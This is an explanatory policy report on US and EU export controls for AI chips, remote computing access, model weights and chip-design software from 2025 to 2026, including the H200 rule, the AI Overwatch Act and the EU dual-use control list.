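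In April 2025 BIS closed this gap by telling Nvidia in a letter that it needed a license to export H20s to China. The requirement took effect at once and also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. US law lets BIS impose such a requirement on a company directly, without changing the control list.

The administration reversed course that summer. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) points out that earlier administrations had maintained that national security controls were not negotiable, whereas this one treated them as a flexible tool of trade policy. In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses for the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308.

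That payment had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. Later in August, Nvidia said the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. In the end, little money was involved because Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, justified such sales with the argument about dependence described in the previous section.

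BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Its rule applies case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit. The B200 is well over both limits.

The H100 is below both limits, although some guides to the rule say otherwise. It has the same processor as the H200 but slower memory. BIS wrote that the policy covers the H200 and its equivalents "as well as less advanced chips".

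The limits alone would have let Nvidia design another chip for China that fit within them, as it did with the A800 and H20. A chip with one of the B200's two dies would have a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, so it would qualify. But the rule is meant only for chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out, and the number of each model that may be exported to China depends on how many Americans have bought. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

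To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify the following:

- The product is in sufficient supply in the United States. Exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for Americans.
- The computing power of all units of that product sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what US customers have received since it went on sale.
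- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, no party to the sale is on the Entity List, and no such user will get remote access.
- The buyer screens its own customers and protects the site where it keeps the chips. The exporter must describe both arrangements.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users who are in, or belong to companies from, China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer also may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users that BIS does not know about.
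- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan and for those going to a Chinese company's data center in a third country. A Chinese company could therefore have a fair chance of getting H200s for a data center in Hangzhou but almost none of getting them for one in Singapore.

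The 25% payment comes from a proclamation of January 14, 2026, not from the BIS rule. In it, Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for imports that help build American technology supply chains. The law firm Covington (2026) explains how the tariff fits with the BIS rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so they presumably become liable for the tariff. A chip declared at $30,000 would incur a tariff of $7,500. Collecting the money on import avoids calling it an export tax, though Khawam notes that critics question the legality of this tariff too.

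The volume limit is loose. Khawam estimates it at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The limit counts US purchases since the product's launch, so it started high, but it will stop rising as US customers switch to newer chips.

BIS can check some of these conditions in the United States, such as the laboratory tests and the American sales figures. Checking what happens to the chips afterwards is much harder, because the exporter mostly passes on what the Chinese buyer has told it. According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the think tank CNAS saw "significant verification challenges" here, since a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, concluded that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable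 and safe at once. Tencent illustrates the difficulty. The Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company, but that list is separate from the BIS rule's test for military users, and Tencent got approval to buy H200s.

### Licenses, import limits and Nvidia's halt

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips. In July the department approved three more buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026).

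Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on July 14 that shipments had begun. He called the number sent to mainland China and Hong Kong "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

By then Beijing had been holding back imports for months. After Trump's announcement in December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders. In January they reportedly said they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. Covington warned at the time that Chinese regulators might block many of the sales that BIS allowed. Beijing later gave some large companies conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips.

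The first deliveries that Beijing approved reached the mainland in August, under import licenses granted case by case. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that each company's US license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Kessler had spoken of shipments a month earlier, perhaps because his count included Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China.

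On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending October 25 and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites Reuters findings from that month that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

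These figures are only partly consistent. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, which is plausible if about eight companies got 10,000 each. But 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion at that price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is even roughly right, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

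Beijing's reasons for turning away chips that Chinese companies want are open to dispute. In early 2026 McGuire thought its refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese developers were so short of computing power. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better", and that imports would not weaken China's resolve to develop its own. Beijing may have been bargaining at first, perhaps for something better than the H200. But a year after Trump's announcement it had let in only small batches, the first of them in August, while a large stock remained across the border. That looks more like rationing, meant to help the biggest developers without letting imports take the market from Chinese chipmakers.

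### The AI Overwatch Act

The January rule alarmed many in Congress because a president who could allow the H200 with a single rule could do the same for Blackwell. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced a bill on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement. The bill would treat AI chip exports much like arms sales. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the draft covered every processor at least as capable as the H20. The committee approved a stricter version in January by 42 votes to 2.

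As introduced in the US House of Representatives, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing a covered chip for China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. Congress could pass a joint resolution in that time to stop the sale. A later committee version would also require BIS to refuse every license for a category of chips.

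In June 2026, Mast offered a detailed amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give Congress notice of sales of any data center chip that meets the outer limits of 3A090, which the amendment copies, or that has a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more. Khawam thought the H20 might escape the processing limits but not the bandwidth limit. According to its datasheet, the H20's bandwidth is almost three times that limit.

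BIS would have to refuse a license for any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same limit as in the January rule, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200 is below that density, at 19.4, but half a B200 would be about as dense as a whole one and would probably be refused a license. For data center chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, BIS would have to refuse any that meet the 3A090 limits on TPP and density. This would rule out new versions designed for China, except very weak ones.

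The power to block individual sales may be hard to use, because a president can veto a joint resolution and Congress would therefore usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale. The bill's procedure comes from a 1976 law on arms exports. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, Khawam writes, and none has ultimately blocked a sale. Congress has more influence over arms sales before the formal notice, when the State Department will usually wait if a senior committee member objects.

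Other parts of the June text are stronger. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information suggesting that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly. It is hard to see how BIS could certify that for Tencent while the Pentagon lists it as a military company. The text would also cancel all existing licenses for covered chips and require BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It could also strand the H200s stored in Hong Kong, because it covers transfers within a country and treats Hong Kong as part of China.

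In return, the bill would make it easier to build data centers elsewhere. Approved US cloud companies could send chips to most countries without a license if they still owned and controlled the chips and had no more than half of their computing power abroad.

Sacks endorsed a social media post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority. Khawam finds the constitutional objection weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and presidents control exports only under laws Congress has passed. Congress also set a precedent in the 1990s when, worried about technology reaching China, it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's.

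### How far the defense bill has got

Congress passes a defense bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. In 2025 they tried this with a chip export measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate passed it, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

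The AI Overwatch Act has got further. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got it into the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats then blocked the Senate bill in mid-July for an unrelated reason, the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Beijing had already objected to the plan to put chip controls in the bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

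On December 8, House Republicans released the final text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the AI Overwatch Act and two related measures, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to all three the week before. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes their momentum partly to anger at Nvidia. Lawmakers had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China and a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer that US prosecutors are investigating over smuggling. Huang has denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

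The final text of the defense bill bans exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The ban in the June text had no end date. The final ban would change little in the short run, because BIS already presumes denial of export licenses for Blackwell chips, but the president could not relax that policy during the 18 months without Congress's approval.

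As of December 9, the House was expected to vote within days. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto within days.

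## Can remote access, software and model weights be controlled?

A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China does not stop a Chinese company from renting them in another country. US rules largely allowed this until November 19, 2026, when BIS began to require licenses for AI chips that serve Chinese customers on a large scale. Software and model weights are harder to control because someone can send them abroad over the internet in minutes.

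### Why renting escaped the rules

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip remotely receives none of these. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not treat a company as exporting a program when it let foreigners run the program on its US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

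The controls of October 2022 left these opinions in place, so even a company on the Entity List could rent chips that nobody could ship to it. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that the United States had listed in 2019, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

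For about a year, Chinese companies may also have been able to buy restricted chips for their own data centers abroad. BIS's 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule raised doubts about whether such sales needed a license, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that they do. It is unclear how many chips were shipped in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them.

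BIS has not published a figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The estimate is rough, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million for 2026. Chinese factories were expected to make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s that year (see the previous section), and the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. Even the low end of the range is well above that output.

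### What the November rule requires

BIS called its new rule "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a license to put AI chips in its own Malaysian data center, but not to rent the same chips from a neighboring one. BIS feared that such companies could train and run models that help develop weapons, spy on or disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as an important step toward keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands".

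A supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (see the first section).

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a B200 has 36,000, so a data center crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H200 or its 334th B200. That is about 95 eight-chip servers of H200s or 42 of B200s. A training run ten times as large as the example in the first section would take more than six years on either cluster. The threshold therefore rules out training a leading model but still allows small models and a fair amount of inference.

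All of a data center's customers from these countries count toward the total, including those that get access indirectly, such as through a reseller. Suppose a Japanese operator rents 500 H200s to a game company in Shanghai and 300 to a start-up in London whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The 800 chips total 12,665,600 TPP, so the operator's supplier needs a license if it knows of the plan.

If the operator moved the start-up's 300 chips to a separate building, each site would be under the threshold, provided the two were not "linked data centers". The rule treats sites as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

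This leaves a way around the rule. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of 20 unrelated operators, 14,000 in all, and no site would cross the threshold if it had no other such customers. The company would find it very hard to train one large model on these chips, because the sites would lack fast connections to each other, but it could still run trained models for many users. BIS might argue that a customer that balances its work across all 20 sites has linked them, but that reading of the rule is untested.

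Whether a supplier breaks the rule depends on what it knows, or sees as highly probable, at the time of the transaction. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A supplier with no reason to expect Chinese customers does not break the rule if the data center takes some on a year later. The owner or operator then needs the license, even if it bought the chips secondhand.

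Data centers that provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Large-scale renting is still possible, but BIS can now refuse it.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less of a security threat. The exemption covers much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It is also hard to enforce, because a cluster used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model, and an operator that does not monitor its customers' work may not notice.

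### The five countries

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is broader because it applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. It also covers transfers within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer that US prosecutors are investigating, is based in Singapore.

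Exporters who use the exemption for US-owned companies have to file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. For example, Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But Microsoft would still need a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies there.

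BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

### Objections on compliance and legal basis

Compliance work falls mainly on data center operators, many of whom have never had to study US export law. They need to trace each customer's ownership, check whether resellers have Chinese clients, and add up computing power across sites. When the House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* predicted similar demands for customer checks and records of individual transactions. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, had earlier warned that attempts to close gaps in the controls could stifle AI innovation.

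The threshold limits this burden. A single customer doesn't matter much until it rents several hundred of the best chips, and a cloud company usually knows its customers of that size. The harder cases are customers that hide their owners and large numbers of small Chinese customers that together cross the threshold.

It is less clear whether BIS has the power to do all this. Its position is strongest for chips that have yet to ship, because it has long required licenses based on what a buyer will do with an item. Chips already in place don't cross a border, but BIS's regulations define an "in-country transfer" as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. On that basis, an operator that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company makes a transfer, even though the chips never move. The operator can reply that BIS twice advised that the regulations did not cover supplying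 computing capacity, and that calling the same service a transfer does not change that.

The dispute also covers earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's assertions about their legal status "contestable". If such a project was already unlawful, its operator could face penalties for what it did before November as well as the cost of adapting.

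On January 12, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes its passage partly to a perceived gap in the agency's powers. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version. The bill does not prove that BIS lacked this power, since Congress sometimes confirms powers an agency already has, but a company challenging the rule would surely cite the bill.

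A foreign data center operator may have little interest in such a challenge, even with a good legal case. It needs new chips every few years and BIS can block their export, so the threat of "future export restrictions" may still be effective.

The process behind the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS, citing the 2018 export control law, put it into effect without prior notice or public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until January 19, 2027. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they knew of no precedent for this. Companies normally ask BIS what a rule's wording means, and BIS will now have to interpret a text that others wrote.

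### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

The Biden administration sought instead to address offshore computing by limiting how many chips most countries could have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Taiwan and ten EU members. The third consisted of China, Macau and the other countries under arms embargoes. Every other country was in the second, including 17 EU members such as Poland and Portugal.

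Each second-tier country got a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, about 50,000 high-end chips, and could double it by making certain commitments to the US government, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Trusted data center companies could get separate authorization. The quotas would have kept any second-tier country from becoming a very large offshore base for Chinese AI, so BIS would not have needed to know exactly who rented each chip. But they would also have limited Poland and India. The November 2026 rule sets no national quotas and relies on suppliers and operators to identify Chinese customers.

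The AI Diffusion Rule also created a control entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. Without it, a country that could not get enough chips to train a leading model could have obtained the finished model instead. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times as many as in the example in the first section. A company could still have sold access to such a model over the internet, but it would have needed a license to put the weights on servers in many countries.

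The rule exempted published weights. US export law generally does not restrict published information, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one. This made sense, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could have narrowed the US control by publishing a strong enough model.

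Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and EU officials worried about their countries' supply of chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including 4E091.

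US export controls therefore have no entry for model weights as of December 9, 2026. General restrictions still apply to weights that a company keeps secret, for example if it wants to send them to an embargoed country or a weapons program.

### Chip-design software

Controls on chip-design software have lasted longer. In August 2022 BIS put export controls on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Leading foundries use these transistors in their newest chips. According to CSIS's *Export Control*, the October 2022 rules also required licenses for design software that would help China's AI or supercomputing.

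In December 2024 BIS restricted design software if the seller knows it will help design advanced chips for production in China. BIS also clarified that a license key, the code that unlocks a program, needs the same permission as the program.

Export controls on chip design software can work mainly because the programs need license keys. Synopsys and Cadence sell their programs for limited periods, and a program stops working when its key expires. Engineers can bypass the key check, but a pirated copy gets no updates or technical support. Designers also need data files from the foundry that describe its manufacturing process, and these change with each generation. An old copy therefore becomes less useful for advanced chips over time, though it may still work well for older ones.

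In May 2025 BIS imposed a much broader control, telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, whose design-software business is largely American, that they needed licenses to supply China. It withdrew the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade truce. The requirement didn't last long enough to show whether Chinese designers could have managed without the software.

### The encryption precedent

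In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, a kind of software that had none of these locks. Until late 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only programs with short keys, commonly of 40 bits. Netscape, for example, offered a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

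People abroad got strong encryption despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. In 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version in books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

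That year, a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing, but by then the government was giving up the restrictions, and it removed most of them in January 2000. The weak encryption made for export stayed in some browsers and servers for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force connections to use it.

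The encryption controls probably made spying easier for the government for a few years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software and the defaults abroad were weaker. But the controls failed against anyone who made a small effort to get strong encryption, because the programs were small, the mathematics was public and skilled programmers lived in many countries.

Published model weights are about as hard to control as the encryption program PGP was. The files are larger, but a determined user can download a model overnight, and a later license requirement cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

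Model weights on a guarded server are harder to obtain than encryption software was. Zimmermann wanted everyone to have his encryption program, PGP, whereas an AI company usually makes its money by keeping the weights private and selling the model's answers. Foreign programmers could also rebuild encryption from textbooks, but recreating a leading model takes thousands of chips as well as the ideas.

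Answers also take up much less space than weights. The 100-billion-weight model in the first section fills 200 gigabytes. A chip that produces 5,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 20 kilobytes of text a second, and sending the whole model at that rate would take about 116 days. An operator can therefore limit outgoing traffic and investigate anything unusual. This protection weakens as the service grows, since a thief who could use the traffic allowance of 1,000 such chips could copy the model in less than three hours.

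Export licensing adds little to these security measures, because spies can steal weights without a license. But a license requirement can stop a company from placing its weights in a poorly guarded foreign data center, or make good security a condition of placing them abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done some of this.

A stolen copy would still need hardware to run on. Two H200s have enough memory for the 200-gigabyte model, so a small group could use it with chips that are easy to buy or rent. Serving millions of people would take thousands of chips, which are much harder to obtain unnoticed.

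## What does the EU control, and who decides?

The European Union requires a license to export the most powerful AI chips, many chipmaking machines and some chip-design software. Unlike the United States, it does not restrict renting chips to foreign customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps the common list of controlled items but issues no licenses. Each of the 27 member states decides on its own exporters' applications.

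The EU controls these exports through Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, which took effect on September 9, 2021. Its Annex I lists more than 1,800 items in ten categories, including electronics and computers. Exporters need authorization to send any of them out of the EU, whatever the destination, but it is much easier to get for Canada than for China.

### How a company gets a license

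Suppose a company in Dresden wants to export servers that contain H200 chips. If the buyer is in Japan, the company can normally use EU001, a general authorization that the EU grants in advance for most listed items. It covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The company registers with the German authorities, but no official reviews the sale beforehand.

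Taiwan and South Korea are not among the ten, although both are central to the chip industry. To sell to a buyer in either country or in China, the Dresden company has to apply to Germany's export office for a license. An individual license covers one exporter and one end user. A global license can cover many items and several countries, but the company must have an internal compliance program to get one. For China, the company would also need permission from BIS, because the chips are subject to US law.

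National authorities weigh their country's international commitments, its foreign and security policy, and the risk of diversion. EU law has no presumption of denial for China or any other country, so two authorities can decide similar sales differently. Before approving a sale, an authority must consult any other member state that has refused essentially the same sale, but it can still approve it.

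The Commission can amend the control list in Annex I by a "delegated act", a regulation that it adopts after consulting national experts. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months. The Commission used its delegated powers under the dual-use regulation seven times up to December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Six acts updated the list, and one removed Russia from the general authorizations after it invaded Ukraine.

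### What the licensing figures say about China

China was the largest destination for individual licenses in 2024. Member states approved €9.6 billion of sales to China under these licenses, 36% of the total for individual licenses, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The United States came second with €2.7 billion. Across all license types and destinations, member states authorized €77.6 billion of trade and refused 487 applications worth €0.2 billion. The refusal figures cover all countries together, so they don't show how often member states refused sales to China.

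Chipmaking equipment seems to have made up little of the Chinese total. It accounted for 9% of the combined value of individual licenses and general authorizations, or between €3 billion and €4 billion. Of that, €3.2 billion was under general authorizations, and most exports under those go to the ten EU001 countries. That leaves less than €1 billion worldwide under individual licenses, where the largest categories were nuclear goods and encryption products.

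This inference has limits. Global licenses made up almost half of all authorized trade, and the Commission does not break down their value by country, so they may include large sales of machines to China. Many older machines needed no license. The figures also predate the November 2025 list, which added most of the chip controls described below.

### Goods that are not on the list

Article 4 of the regulation lets authorities require a license for an unlisted item because of its intended use. It covers use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or missiles that can deliver them, "military end use" in a country under an arms embargo, and use as parts for military goods exported from the EU without permission. The exporter needs a license once the authority has told it about the suspected use. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether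 to require a license.

Member states can set a lower threshold for requiring a license. In Flanders and Wallonia, an exporter needs one if it has grounds for suspecting one of these uses, according to a European Commission note on national measures (2026).

The EU's definition of military end use is fairly narrow. It covers building an item into military goods, using equipment to develop, produce or maintain such goods, and using unfinished products in an arms factory. An army's use of ordinary servers to run its payroll or sort satellite images may therefore fall outside it.

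The military rule in Article 4 applies to exports to China only if China counts as a country under an arms embargo. European leaders declared an embargo on the arms trade with China at a summit in Madrid in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and it still stands. But the declaration probably does not trigger the rule, because the regulation counts only embargoes based on a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The Madrid text was a political declaration by the European Council, which consists of the heads of government and is separate from the Council of ministers, and the EU never turned it into a binding act.

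National authorities apply Article 4, so one of them could still take a broader view and require its exporters to get licenses that their competitors in a neighboring country do not need. On the narrower reading, an EU company could sell an unlisted chip to a Chinese tank factory without an EU license. Selling it to a Chinese missile factory could require one, because China's missiles can carry nuclear weapons and the rule on such weapons applies to every country. BIS, by contrast, treats China as a country under a US arms embargo.

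Article 5 covers unlisted surveillance technology that governments might use for repression or serious human rights abuses. It applies to items specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from computer or telephone systems. An AI chip does not fit that description, but a program that sifts intercepted messages might. In 2024, member states received 320 applications for cyber-surveillance items, including listed ones, and refused 13.

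### National lists

A member state can act alone under Article 9 to control items the EU has not listed, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power for ASML's lithography machines, which the next section covers. Spain, France, Italy and Germany adopted their own lists in 2023 and 2024, covering items such as quantum computers and advanced chip technology.

Each national list binds only exporters in the country that adopted it. Article 10 lets other member states require licenses based on its entries, and the Commission publishes a compilation of the lists so that they can do this. It issued the latest one in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Suppose a dealer in Belgium wants to export a secondhand machine to China, and the machine appears only on the Dutch list. The Belgian authorities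 can require a license because of the Dutch entry, but they don't have to. If they don't, the dealer can ship the machine without one, even though the same sale from Rotterdam would need a license. In 2025 the Commission recommended that governments share more information about how they use these powers, but doing so is voluntary.

### Russia's veto and the "500 series"

National control lists multiplied because the usual process for updating the EU's common list, Annex I, had stalled. The Commission used to copy into Annex I whatever the international export control groups had agreed. For most electronics, the relevant group was the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any change. The groups agreed on few changes in 2024, which the European Commission (2025) blamed on Russia's behavior since its invasion of Ukraine.

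In its January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed a way around the veto. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, the Commission would use delegated acts under Article 17 to add items that most members of a regime supported but a few had blocked. On May 23, 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission adopted a new list on September 8 and published it on November 14 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The list took effect the next day.

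In EU codes, the first digit after the letter shows where a control comes from. Entry 3A001 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, 3A101 from the Missile Technology Control Regime and 3A201 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The new items have a 5 in that position, as in 3A501, because they come from commitments that the member states accepted although the regime concerned had not reached consensus.

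For example, software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors has the ordinary number 3D006 because Wassenaar's members, including Russia, agreed to control it in December 2021. Know-how for producing such chips has a 500-series number, 3E505.

The legal basis for the 500 series is open to argument. Article 17 lets the Commission amend the list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of international regimes. The Commission reads this as covering commitments that the regime as a whole never adopted. A critic could reply that a country accepts a commitment "as a member" only when the regime agrees on one, and that Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar. But neither Parliament nor the Council objected. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* calls the result a shift in export control policy.

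### The chip threshold

The 2025 list controlled chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The entry, 3A501.a.16, calculates TPP in the same way as the American 3A090. A companion entry, 4A507, covers computers and components that contain such chips.

The EU test was simpler than the American one and covered fewer chips. It did not consider performance density, so a small, dense chip could fall outside the controls. The US list starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or 1,600 for sufficiently dense chips. The EU test also did not distinguish between data center chips and gaming cards.

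| Chip | TPP | US entry 3A090 | EU entry 3A501.a.16, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Not listed, but BIS requires a license | Not listed |
| Quarter-size H100 (hypothetical) | about 3,960 | Listed for its density | Not listed |
| A100 | 4,992 | Listed | Not listed |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | Listed | Not listed |
| H200 | 15,832 | Listed | Listed |
| B200 | 36,000 | Listed | Listed |

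The Commission's explanatory note to the entry contains an error. It gives two examples of chips that just reach the threshold of 6,000, one with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one with 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first is correct, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the US threshold, so the second example seems to be left over from the US text. Exporters should use the 6,000 in the entry itself.

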